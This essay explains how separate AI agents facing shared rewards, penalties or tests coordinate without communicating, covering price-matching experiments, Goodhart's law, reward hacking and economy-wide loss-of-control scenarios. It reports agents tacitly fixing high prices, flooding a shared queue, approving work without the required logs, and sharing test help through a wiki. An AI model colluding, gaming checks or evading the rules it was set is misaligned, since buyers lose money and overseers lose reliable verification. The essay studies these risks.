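# When AI systems share incentives: coordination without communication, its benefits and its risks

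## How separate AI systems come to share incentives

Separate AI systems can coordinate without communicating when they all face the same reward, penalty or test. Economists know this pattern from firms that compete in one market, and computer scientists see it when they train several programs together. It has become more important in practice as companies deploy large numbers of AI agents. An agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that acts toward a goal with little supervision.

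In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a simulated market with three to eight agents as sellers. Each agent had the same wholesale cost and aimed to maximise its own profit. After Anthropic removed every direct channel between them, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. In a real market, this would have cost customers money. The same tendency to coordinate might be welcome among cars approaching the same junction.

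### Where correlated incentives come from

Correlated incentives are rewards, penalties or selection tests that push several separate systems in the same direction. The simplest kind is a shared reward. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave groups of four agents one joint score that depended only on how many of them chose to take part in an activity. Game theorists call a game in which all players receive the same reward a common-interest game.

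AI systems can also share an incentive because they all face the same penalty. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) built a simulated environment in which every agent paid ten credits of upkeep per round and was shut down if its balance fell below zero.

Selection pressure is a process that keeps, copies or deploys the systems that score best on some test. When a developer scores many versions and keeps the best, the survivors share whatever habits raised the score, even if they never receive the results. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which a search for more profitable prompts produced instructions for pricing agents to hold steady discounts relative to rivals and avoid ties. Agents with these instructions coordinated on high prices more stably than agents with the original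 ones, including in new markets.

Agents with correlated incentives do not always have common interests. Ezaki's four agents gained or lost together, whereas sellers who each keep their own profit can gain at one another's expense. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, calculated profits in a simulated market of four sellers with a unit cost of 1.00. If all four charge 2.05, the price that maximises their joint profit, each earns 0.20 per round. If one seller alone cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and each rival earns 0.08. Charging 2.05 is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium price in this market is 1.33, at which each seller earns 0.08. A price above the one-round Nash equilibrium price is called supracompetitive.

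The "one-round" condition matters because when the same sellers meet repeatedly, the prospect of retaliation can hold a high price in place. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that repeated-game theory establishes which outcomes can last but does not predict which of them a given set of adaptive agents will reach. Finding that out requires experiments and market data.

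Lee's figures also illustrate an externality, which is an effect of one actor's choice on others that isn't reflected in the actor's own reward. When one seller cuts its price, it gains 0.14 and its three rivals together lose about 0.36. Buyers bear an externality when prices rise together. About 24 percent of them buy nothing at a price of 2.05, compared with 2 percent at 1.33, and no seller's profit reflects their loss. Externalities can also harm the agents themselves. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They started background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

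### Four reasons for acting alike

AI systems can behave alike for reasons other than a shared incentive. The sellers in Anthropic's market had the same goal, probably ran on the same or closely related models, and could all read the board. Any of these might explain the matching prices. Where agents can talk to each other, their messages might also explain similar behaviour.

Systems with a common origin share a model or training data and would make the same choice under many different incentives. Lee's sellers had to post an opening price before seeing any rival's. Every seller running on Google's Gemini opened at 3.00 and every seller running on Claude opened at 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. The profit motive was the same for both models, and both prices exceed what even a perfect cartel would charge, so the incentive cannot explain the exact figures. Researchers call it a monoculture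 when many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that make similar mistakes.

Agents that observe public signals can converge even when they have no incentive to do so. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes a study in which agents chose between two meaningless options, with no right answer and no reward for agreeing. The researchers drew one agent at a time, showed it what all the others currently favoured and asked it to choose again. *AI도 사람처럼 눈치 보고 다수 의견 따른다* (유, 2026), a Korean newspaper report on the same work, states that groups of 50 agents reached complete agreement in all 20 trials with Claude 3 Opus and with GPT-4 Turbo. Groups using the weaker Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not reach complete agreement. These are old models, and the result may not apply to current ones.

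Exchanging messages is the most familiar way for AI systems to coordinate. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers that could write to each other kept their asking prices above the competitive level, while sellers without a channel did so only for the first ten rounds. Sellers that cannot communicate evidently do not always keep prices high, even if they did in Anthropic's market.

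Tacit coordination means acting in step without messages or agreement, by responding to the same incentives or public signals. Riemer, Tosato and colleagues argue in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* that antitrust law relies on explicit agreements and so has no mechanism against tacit collusion, which can have the same effect on prices as explicit collusion.

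In practice the reasons overlap. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) examines thousands of agents that, in June 2026, found a small public wiki they could edit from inside their closed test environments. They used it to help one another pass a timed test. The wiki preserved what each agent could see before it wrote. Simple models of copying, each with one adjustable number, reproduced how many agents met on a page and which name fragments they reused. The agents plausibly wanted help because of the test, and copying explains where they went for it.

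### How an experiment separates them

The remedy is to change one of the four and hold the others fixed. Ezaki and colleagues did this for a public signal. Their agents exchanged no messages, and the agents in each group used the same model and shared a loss of (*f* − *q*)², where *f* is the fraction of the group that takes part and *q* is the target fraction, here one third. If four agents each take part independently with probability one third, the average loss is 0.056. If all four always make the same choice and take part one third of the time, it is 0.222.

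Each prompt carried an identifier, a long string of digits with no bearing on the task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol mostly took part when that string, read as a number, fell in the lowest third of its range. When each agent had a different random identifier, this habit made the agents' choices effectively independent, and losses stayed near the level expected from independent choices. When Ezaki and colleagues then gave all four agents the same identifier, 91 percent of groups were unanimous, compared with 19 percent expected by chance, and the loss rose to 0.21. The loss would have been smaller, at 0.111, if no agent had ever taken part. With no identifier in the prompt, 39 percent of GPT-6 Sol's groups were unanimous, close to the 33 percent expected by chance, so a common origin and a common reward could not have caused this result on their own in that model.

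*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) varied the incentive by pairing a patient pricing agent, which valued the next round's profit at 95 percent of the current round's, with one told to consider only immediate profit. The impatient agent tried to undercut the patient one, and high prices became harder to sustain. However, the same incentive does not guarantee the same behaviour across models. Lee kept the prompt, payoffs and visible prices constant and changed only which models ran the four sellers. Four Claude sellers captured on average 79 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, while four sellers on a small GPT model captured none, and their prices never settled.

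Prompts complicate such comparisons because a sentence that looks like background can work as an incentive. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) examined agents that privately disagreed with a group. Their prompts included a remark that the others seemed supportive and an instruction to fit in. The experimenters removed each sentence separately, then both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 conformed in 89.5 percent of cases with the full prompt and in 70.1 percent with neither sentence. The paper attributes the remaining conformity to watching the conversation. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, conformed more when both sentences were removed.

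The wording of a prompt can change what a language model treats as its incentive, even when the payoffs stay the same. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) found that agents set higher prices when the prompt stressed long-run profit than when it mentioned the extra sales a lower price brings, though neither prompt told them to collude. Perrault and Wilder asked GPT-5.6 Sol whether it would accept its own shutdown so that another instance could receive 10,000 extra credits. It usually agreed when the prompt called the other instance its "continuation" and almost never when the prompt called it a "fork", although the two descriptions were otherwise identical.

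### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Rewards and tests rarely measure exactly what their designers want. They usually measure a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as clicks for interest. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once it becomes a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a narrower point about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail when it becomes a target.

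The regressional variant requires only that the measure equal the goal plus a random error. Whoever picks the highest score then picks partly for luck. A company that tests a thousand similar systems once and deploys the winner should expect it to score lower on a second test. If true quality and error follow normal distributions of equal spread, the company should expect only half of the winner's measured lead over the average to be real. Every inexact measure has this problem to some degree.

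Extremal failure happens when optimizing for a measure pushes a system outside the range where anyone has checked the measure. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for, so a rule that links its readings to storm damage fails in the worst storms.

In the causal variant, intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A teacher who alters records to raise pupils' grades, for example, improves the measure without teaching the pupils anything.

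Adversarial failure requires other actors with goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly legendary, of a British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India. People bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more snakes than before. The same failure can occur in groups of AI systems, because when many systems can earn the same reward, only one has to discover how to exploit it and the rest can copy the method.

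Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, a Polish press report, describes an experiment in which pairs of agents checked each other's work and earned a joint bonus for accurate verdicts. The rules forbade approving work without a full log of it, but the logs were too long to send. Most pairs came to approve the work anyway. Some negotiated this openly, some did it after one agent saw its partner benefit, and others did it without communicating. The work was usually correct, so the approvals were usually accurate. The bonus rewarded that accuracy but not the checking that the rule was meant to ensure.

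### Two claims to test

The hopeful claim is that shared incentives yield useful coordination. A testable version is that systems under one reward, penalty or test serve the people who rely on them better than the same systems would under separate incentives, without needing to exchange messages. Groups that share a goal but still get in each other's way are evidence against this. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists such miscoordination as a main way for groups of agents to fail, alongside conflict and collusion. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) reports that agents failed to help one another even when the helper lost nothing by helping. Successful coordination would also be weak evidence for the claim if agents with unrelated goals did equally well because they ran on the same model.

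The worry is that shared incentives turn many systems into one larger optimiser of a flawed measure. An optimiser is any process that searches for whatever scores highest. For this to happen, the systems together must push the measure further than any of them could alone, and that extra push must harm the goal the measure stands for. It does not happen when the systems' efforts cancel out, as when sellers undercut each other and buyers benefit.

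Both claims can hold in different settings, and which one holds may depend on how the agents are rewarded. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson warns that fully cooperative training could make agents defer too readily to a group, that rewarding individual contribution encourages free-riding and false claims of credit, and that competitive training might lead to conflict. He reasons from a handful of recent incidents and has not measured these effects side by side. The judgment can also depend on whose interests count. For example, sellers who match prices have coordinated successfully, but their buyers lose.

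## What theory predicts when many systems pursue one measure

The hopeful claim rests on a result in game theory. In a common-interest game, every joint choice that maximises the reward is a Nash equilibrium. All players receive the same reward, so when it is already as high as possible, no player can gain by switching alone. The group needs no promises or threats of retaliation to stay there. Lee's simulated market lacks this property, because a seller there gains 0.14 by undercutting the price that maximises joint profit.

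A common reward also lets a group improve one step at a time, because any change that raises one player's reward raises everyone's by the same amount. If the number of joint choices is finite and players take turns, switching only when the reward rises, they eventually reach a Nash equilibrium. If they all move at once, they may never reach one. For example, two robots blocking each other in a corridor can both move to one side, then both move to the other, and continue indefinitely.

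The equilibrium they reach may also be poor. Suppose two agents earn 10 each if both choose A, 6 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Once both have chosen B, neither can do better by switching alone, so they may never both switch to A. Agents can also miss the best outcome when there are several equally good ones. If ten agents must all pick the same one of two options and each picks at random, they succeed on average once in 512 attempts.

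Ezaki's participation game from the previous section has this difficulty. With four agents and a target of one third, the group does best when exactly one agent takes part, for a loss of 0.007. This can happen in four ways, one for each agent, and all four are equilibria. However, identical agents with no way to tell themselves apart cannot settle which one should take part. If they each take part independently with the same probability, their average loss is at least 0.053.

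*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) describes a case in which agents with identical goals waste money bidding against each other for a fixed resource. Each agent's share is proportional to its bid, and money spent on bidding can't be spent on using the resource. Two agents with 10 units each could bid 1 apiece, share the resource equally and have 18 units left between them. If they bid 5 apiece, they get the same shares but have only 10 units left. Manheim argues that agents without coordination will overspend in this way. If equal shares and low bids are best for the group, the equilibrium result implies that agents who reached low bids would keep them. Since their rewards do not conflict, the waste comes from failing to anticipate one another's bids.

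These results hold whatever the reward measures. A group that has maximised clicks is as stable as one that has maximised something people value. If one member served people better but reduced total clicks, it would lower everyone's reward, including its own. A common reward therefore benefits people only to the extent that it reflects what they want.

### When errors stop cancelling

A group of AI systems with shared incentives may optimize a flawed measure further than any member could alone. This can happen because the members make the same errors, because they try more options between them, or because their separate efforts add up.

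Suppose that many systems each estimate how useful some action would be, and that each estimate contains an error. If the errors are independent, overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out in the average. If they are correlated, much of the error remains. The variance of the average error of *n* systems is

*s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*],

where *s*² is the variance of one system's error and *r* is the correlation between any two systems' errors. The systems' own variances contribute *s*²/*n* to this total, and the correlations between pairs contribute *s*²*r*(*n* − 1)/*n*. One can think of *r* as the share of the variance that comes from a common source, such as the same training data. Averaging reduces the rest of the error but leaves this part untouched.

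With 100 systems and a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average is 0.307*s*², about the same as with 3.3 independent systems. Adding more systems hardly helps, because even an unlimited number could not do better than 3.33 independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, 100 systems would do about as well as 50 independent ones.

Correlated errors can greatly change what the group does. If each of the 100 systems acts on its own estimate, their combined error has a standard deviation of 10*s* when the errors are independent and about 55*s* when the correlation is 0.3. The correlated group makes a much larger mistake in one direction, even though each member is as accurate as before.

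This kind of failure is hard to notice because, as Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns, similar agents failing together can look like genuine agreement. An operator sees that several agents checked the work, reached the same conclusion with high confidence and raised no concerns. The formula shows how little evidence such agreement may provide, but it is still optimistic because it assumes that errors average out to zero over many tasks. If a flawed reward has taught every system to overvalue the same thing, averaging does not reduce that bias.

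### When more systems search for a high score

A group of systems can also try more options than one system can. This makes the group a stronger optimiser if someone keeps the best result or the other systems copy it. The simplest case is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law from the previous section, in which the proxy equals the true value plus a random error.

Suppose that a score is the sum of true value and error, which are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 100 tries has an expected score of 3.55, of which 1.77 is true value and the rest is error. The expected true value is 1.09 with ten tries and 2.29 with a thousand. More search still helps, but the score overstates the winner's true value by a growing amount.

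The outcome depends on how common extreme errors are, and they are far more common in a heavy-tailed distribution than in a normal one. As a simplified example, suppose that 99 tries in 100 are scored without error. The other one hits a fault in the measure that adds a huge amount to its score, and this amount varies so much that true value never affects which of two faulty tries scores higher. If any try hits the fault, a faulty try wins, and its expected true value is average. With *n* tries, the winner's expected true value is therefore 0.99ⁿ times the expected maximum of *n* normal draws.

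| Number of tries | Winner's expected true value, normal errors | Winner's expected true value, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 30 | 1.44 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | less than 0.01 |

If a measure is exact for most tries but scores a rare few far too high, a small search finds a better system than it would if the errors were normally distributed, because most tries are measured perfectly. A search of a thousand tries almost always includes one of the overrated ones and selects it, so the winner is no better than a random pick. A developer who tested the measure on ten systems would probably conclude that it was excellent.

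Both calculations assume that error is independent of value. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption in *The Strong, weak and benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. They find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both the goal and the gap between goal and measure are light-tailed, meaning extremes are rare. They also give an example with a heavy-tailed gap in which over-optimisation occurs. The heavy-tailed case matters in practice because a software exploit that earns full marks for no work is much more like a rare, huge error than ordinary noise.

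Correlation between systems reduces the highest scorer's lead over the average. If the scores of 100 systems have a correlation of 0.3, that lead is about 16 percent smaller than if the systems were independent, because similar systems partly repeat one another's attempts. Making a group more diverse therefore widens its search for flaws in the measure, although it also helps the group's errors cancel. Whether diversity makes the group safer depends on whether the group averages its members' judgments or copies its highest scorer.

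### When small pushes add up

The number of systems can matter even if they make no errors and never learn from one another. As an illustration, suppose that each of *n* systems pushes a measure up by 1, so that the total push is *A* = *n*, and that the total benefit to people is

*A* − *A*²/20.

One system produces a benefit of 0.95. Ten produce 5, which is the maximum. Twenty produce 0, so people would be as well off with no systems, and thirty produce −15. The measure itself rises by 1 with each added system. The formula isn't based on real data, but it shows why testing one system can mislead. The system that scored 0.95 in the test behaves the same when it is one of thirty causing harm.

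The harm in this example comes from rewarding the push instead of the benefit. If all the systems received the total benefit as a common reward, an eleventh system would lower its own reward by joining. The systems would then only have to work out which ten should act, which is the same coordination problem as in Ezaki's game.

Manheim analyses a similar effect, which he calls group overoptimisation. Several agents try to increase a measure, but increasing it beyond a certain level works against their goal. No agent can reach that level alone, but together they exceed it. In a second model, each agent controls its own variable and cannot see the others'. The benefit is a constant plus the sum of the variables until the sum passes a threshold, after which it is the constant minus the sum. If the threshold is 20 and each agent contributes 1, the twentieth agent adds 1 to the benefit and the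 twenty-first reduces it by 41. Manheim compares this to fishing fleets in separate regions, each of which sees only its local catch until the whole fish population collapses.

The two shapes call for different precautions. When benefit follows *A* − *A*²/20, the fifth system adds 0.55 and the tenth adds 0.05, so anyone who measures the benefit as the group grows can anticipate the problem. Those measurements would not reveal a sudden threshold in advance, so predicting one requires knowledge of the wider system.

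Manheim calls both of these accidental steering, in which several agents together change a system in a way that at least one of them did not anticipate. It is one of five types of failure in his classification. Another is coordination failure, in which agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, as in the bidding example. The other three involve an opponent that exploits gaps in another agent's model of the world, feeds the agent false or filtered data, or tampers directly with the agent's reward or output. Correlated incentives can cause accidental steering and coordination failure without hostile intent.

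His definition counts a failure only when an agent's behaviour leads to a worse outcome for that agent because of what others do. It therefore misses sellers that raise prices together and keep the profit, although their buyers lose. The classification also needs the idea of an externality to cover every case in which shared incentives do damage.

Manheim also considers remedies that limit how hard each agent optimises, such as the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best few options instead of taking the single best. He concludes that such limits can help an agent avoid overoptimising by accident but do not prevent failures that arise from interaction between agents. In the example above, whoever set the limit would have to know how many systems there were. If thirty systems each pushed one third as hard, the total push would be 10 and the benefit would be at its maximum, but with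 ninety systems the same limit would bring the benefit back to −15.

### When a rising score begins to do harm

These calculations all assume a particular relation between the measure and the goal. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) studied how often optimising a proxy goes from helpful to harmful in problems that weren't designed to produce that result. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The researchers created many small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. For each one, they drew a true reward at random and blended it with a second random reward to make a series of increasingly inaccurate proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure and recorded the true reward.

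The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments, and did not fall in the rest. This percentage depends on the environments and proxies tested, so it cannot be used to predict how often deployed systems will behave this way. The experiments do show that this reversal can happen without an adversary or a deliberately bad measure, though it is far from universal.

Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why pursuing a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it. They represent each policy, or way of behaving, as a point whose coordinates record how often the system takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible points form a solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy gets more reward the further it lies in that direction. If the directions of the proxy and the true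 reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction at first raises both. Eventually the path reaches a face of the solid and has to continue along it, which may lower the true reward.

Suppose, for example, that a system can choose any non-negative *x* and *y* with 2*x* + *y* no greater than 3. The true reward is *x* and the proxy is *x* + *y*. Starting from zero, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to increase *x* and *y* equally until they reach the limit at (1, 1), which raises the true reward to 1. The system can still raise the proxy from 2 to 3 by moving along the limit to (0, 3), but this lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.

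This is why a less accurate proxy and more pressure both raise the risk. Each time the path meets a new face, it has to change direction, and it then gains less proxy reward per step. Karwowski and colleagues use that slowdown in a method that takes an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and stops once the proxy's rate of gain falls below a threshold that depends on that limit. In the example above, a limit of 45 degrees would stop the system at (1, 1).

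The method prevented a fall in true reward in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. It also gives up reward in the two-dimensional example, where the true reward could have reached 1.5 at (1.5, 0). The guarantee depends on the estimated angle, so the method may stop too late if the proxy is less accurate than the designers believe.

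Karwowski and colleagues studied only single systems. Their geometric analysis extends directly to a team under one central controller, since such a team is mathematically a single agent with more possible actions. Systems that choose independently can't reach every point a central controller could, and the points they can reach need not form a solid with flat faces. The stopping guarantee therefore does not automatically apply to them. In practice, the combined effect may also have gone too far even if each developer stops its own system in time.

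Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, set out conditions under which almost any fixed objective that judges a system only by outcomes leads to catastrophe once the system is capable enough. To avoid this with a better objective, the designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what people want. In their example, an untrained robot that acts at random falls over and does little harm, but a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary objective would rearrange the world to suit that objective.

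Their conclusion depends on the assumption that most possible outcomes are much worse than the present, so that strong optimisation of the wrong objective usually ends badly. This is plausible for a system that can reshape everything, but much less so for one that sets prices or controls traffic lights. They also prove that limiting capability by the right amount averts catastrophe and yields valuable results, which matches the peak at ten systems in the earlier illustration. If many systems are more capable together, limiting each one would not be enough.

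### Does incomplete evaluation make reward hacking inevitable?

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that reward hacking follows from incomplete testing and that no training method can eliminate it. They adapt an economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers with several duties shift their effort towards those their employer can measure.

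In Wang and Huang's version, a task has *N* qualities that matter, such as accuracy and clarity, but the evaluation scores only *K* of them. The system divides a fixed amount of effort among all *N*. A number *λ* between 0 and 1 measures how much the reward drives its behaviour, rather than a concern for the designer's goal that training has already instilled. If a quality has true importance *w* and reward weight *r*, the system acts as if its importance were *λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w*. For an unscored quality, this is only (1 − *λ*)*w*, so the system puts less effort into it than the designer would like.

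Suppose two qualities matter equally, but the evaluation scores only one. Let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it, let the reward weight equal the true weight, and set *λ* to 0.5. The system then spends 80 percent of its effort on the scored quality and 20 percent on the other, while the designer would want an even split. The total value is only about 5 percent below the best possible. If *λ* is 0.9, the loss rises to about 23 percent. In this model, some distortion is certain, but it may be small or large.

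Wang and Huang present their assumptions as ones no alignment researcher should deny. The most general is that an evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does, but this alone doesn't produce the distortion they predict. A single score equal to the true weighted sum of all the qualities would have one dimension, yet a system that maximised it would divide its effort exactly as the designer wished. The distortion comes from a further assumption, that some qualities receive no weight in the reward at all. Wang and Huang object that a single overall score discards most of the information about quality. It does, but a system needs only enough information to identify which changes would be improvements. In practice, nobody knows how to build a perfect score for a complicated task, so the further assumption may often hold. Whether it does depends on the particular evaluation, and it doesn't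 follow from the fact that evaluation is finite.

The result also depends on the fixed amount of effort, because effort added to one quality must come from another. A system that still cared about the unscored qualities would not have to neglect them if it could spend more computing time when offered more reward. The model also assumes that each quality depends only on the effort spent on it. If careful reasoning improves both accuracy and clarity, rewarding one will improve the other. Wang and Huang accept that this would weaken the effect but argue that it would not remove it.

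Wang and Huang's second main result concerns systems that use many tools. Each tool can interact with every other, so the number of qualities that matter grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Ten tools have 45 possible pairs, and a hundred have 4,950. If evaluators can't keep up, their coverage, the share of qualities they score, falls towards zero. Wang and Huang conclude that distortion then grows beyond that of any system with fixed coverage. They cite their first result to support the claim that distortion rises as coverage falls, but that result does not establish the claim.

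The same square-root example contradicts the claim. With *λ* at 0.5 and reward weights equal to true weights, the loss is greatest, at about 6 percent, when the evaluation scores one third of the qualities. The loss is only 0.5 percent at 1 percent coverage, and there is none when the evaluation scores nothing, because the system then acts only on its concern for the designer's goal. But if the same total reward is concentrated on 1 percent of the qualities, about 80 percent of the value is lost. The warning about tools therefore depends on how strongly developers reward the small part of the work they can check.

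Wang and Huang leave groups of agents to future research, but their counting argument might apply to them too. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs. A test that scores each agent separately gives no weight to the effects agents have on one another, so every developer who uses such a test leaves out these effects.

### Could the problem spread through a whole economy?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects that as this kind of optimisation becomes widespread, it will advance quickly measured goals faster than the goals people really care about. His influential argument is that machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, but trial and error works best when people can measure the results quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many forms of persuasion and see which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he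 wants is much harder to do this way, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded.

At first people would notice the failures and improve the measures. As the systems became more complicated, people would need AI to make these improvements too, and would have to judge them by other measures. Eventually, he argues, millions of systems pursuing simple goals would together work against attempts at reform. People might grow richer for some time while losing influence over where society was heading.

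The weakest step in this argument is the claim that people would lose the ability to correct the measures. Critics point out that companies already replace measures that work badly. YouTube, for example, stopped maximising clicks alone and began to use feedback from viewers. Relying on AI need not prevent people from improving it, just as relying on electricity does not prevent them from improving power stations. Christiano has accepted part of this criticism, and regards AI systems that seek power for themselves as the main way the problem would become permanent. If he is right, shared proxies can do continuing damage even if AI systems do not seek power, but an irreversible loss of control requires more than shared proxies.

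Andrew Critch puts less weight on the goals of individual systems. His essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes companies that adopt AI managers because competitors that do so make decisions faster. Highly automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another and maximise production. People enjoy cheap goods for a while, and regulators struggle to keep up. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need but machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

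Critch tells the story in several versions, which differ in whether companies automate management or engineering first and whether banks fall behind or automate themselves. The outcome is the same each time because competitive pressure rewards whichever company takes the next step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others continue and the straggler catches up, so it may be easier to change the whole group's plan than to divert one person. He therefore recommends reducing competitive pressure and creating more cooperative ways for companies to interact, as well as giving each AI system better goals.

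Critics have asked why well-designed systems would lose in this competition. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could also automate fully and produce efficiently, then use its wealth to benefit them. This is a good reply to the claim that competition must favour systems that ignore their owners' interests. It is less convincing about effects on everyone else, because a company can serve its shareholders well while draining a river that other people depend on. Critch's scenario therefore requires large externalities and governments that fail to restrain them. Critch makes both easy to imagine but does not estimate how likely they are.

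K. Eric Drexler questions whether many AI systems would act as one. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a Future of Humanity Institute report, he proposed thinking of advanced AI as a range of services that perform particular tasks, rather than as a single mind pursuing its own goal. He later described "open agencies", in which people combine systems with different roles to carry out large projects. One system might propose plans while others look for problems in them.

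One objection is that dividing the work this way either leaves out the most important part of intelligence or puts so much of it into one component that the original danger returns. Drexler replied that his argument places no limit on how intelligent the components may be. He claims that collusion among superintelligent question-answering systems can readily be avoided. Some readers who find this persuasive add that avoiding collusion takes careful design and many systems, and that two very capable systems left to face each other would probably collude.

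Drexler's argument only partly addresses the worry about shared incentives, because it concerns collusion, in which systems cooperate against the people using them. Shared incentives can cause harm without collusion, as when thirty systems that know nothing of one another each push slightly in the same direction. Different roles and training should make the systems' errors less correlated, but they do not reduce the combined push, and they may help the group find more flaws in a measure. A critic rewarded by the same score as the planner it checks might also have little reason to object to a plan that raises the score. Diversity protects people in this case only if the systems have different incentives as well as different designs.

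### Two questions to ask of each case

Testing one system cannot show whether the measure still tracks the aim when many systems pursue it. That requires evidence of how the people affected fare as the number of systems grows or the search for high scores intensifies. A rising score is not such evidence, because the score also rises throughout in the examples where people end up worse off.

When several systems pursue the same measure, their actions can help or crowd each other. They help if one system's action makes another's more valuable, as when one robot steps left so the other can pass on the right. They crowd each other if each action makes the next less valuable, as when agents flood a queue with requests or bid against partners who share their goal. Actions that help the systems can still hurt everyone else, as when sellers keep prices high together.

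## Cooperative games with one team reward

Team games are a favourable test of the hopeful claim, because the players have a common interest and the score usually measures exactly what the designers want. If coordination fails here, neither a conflict of interest nor a badly chosen goal can explain it.

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical example called Fetch. Two agents in a small maze collect objects at one end and carry them to the other. The team earns 3 points for each pickup and 5 for each delivery, whichever agent makes it. Each agent sees only a few squares around itself and chooses among eight actions, such as stepping forward or turning left.

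### Training together and acting separately

One way to train such a team is to treat it as a single agent under a central controller, but the number of joint actions grows rapidly with the size of the team. Two agents with eight actions each have 64 joint actions, and ten agents have more than a billion. The controller would also need every agent's observations. Alternatively, each agent can learn alone from the team score and treat its teammates as part of the environment, but that environment then changes whenever a teammate learns.

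Sunehag and colleagues combined the two approaches. Each agent has a network that takes in its observations and assigns a number to every action the agent could take. During training, a program adds the numbers for the actions the agents chose and treats the sum as a prediction of the team's future reward. The program then adjusts all the networks to reduce the prediction error.

After training, each agent takes the action with its own highest number. A sum of separate terms is highest when each term is highest, so the agents make the same joint choice as a controller maximising the sum would, without exchanging anything.

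Adding one number per agent, each based only on that agent's choice, can't represent the rewards in every game. Suppose two agents earn 1 if they choose the same one of two options and 0 if they choose differently. The rewards for the two matching pairs add up to 2, and the rewards for the two mismatched pairs add up to 0. If each reward were the sum of the agents' separate numbers, these totals would be equal, because both would include each agent's number for each option exactly once.

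### Working out who earned the score

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which agent's actions produced a reward. If one agent in Fetch wanders into a corner while its partner makes a delivery, the team still earns 5 points. An agent that learns alone may then learn that wandering earns points. The problem gets harder as the team grows. If ten agents contribute independent and equally variable amounts, each accounts for only 10 percent of the variance in the score.

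One result of a shared team reward is the "lazy agent", which leaves the work to others. Sunehag and colleagues give the example of a two-player football team rewarded for goals. Once one player shoots better than the other, the weaker player's shots usually lead to worse results, so it learns to stop shooting and never improves. Unlike a human free-rider, who saves effort at other people's expense, the weaker player gains nothing from this failure to learn, because a lower team score also lowers its own reward.

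Across seven tasks, splitting the predicted reward among the agents worked much better than central control or having each agent learn separately. But agents with separate networks became lazy in a version of Fetch with a single narrow corridor. Agents that shared one network, with labels for their roles, learned this task perfectly.

The problem has returned with language models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied pairs of agents solving mathematics problems, with one agent planning and the other carrying out the steps. The agents exchanged messages, so the study doesn't test coordination without communication, but they did share a reward, since every turn received the same credit for the final answer. After training, the second agent often returned blanks or repeated what the planner had written.

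Accuracy on the 500 problems in MATH500 was 75.0 percent before this training and 74.4 percent after it, a difference of three problems that could be chance. For better evidence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to each message and measured how much the next one changed. By this measure, the second agent's influence fell markedly during training.

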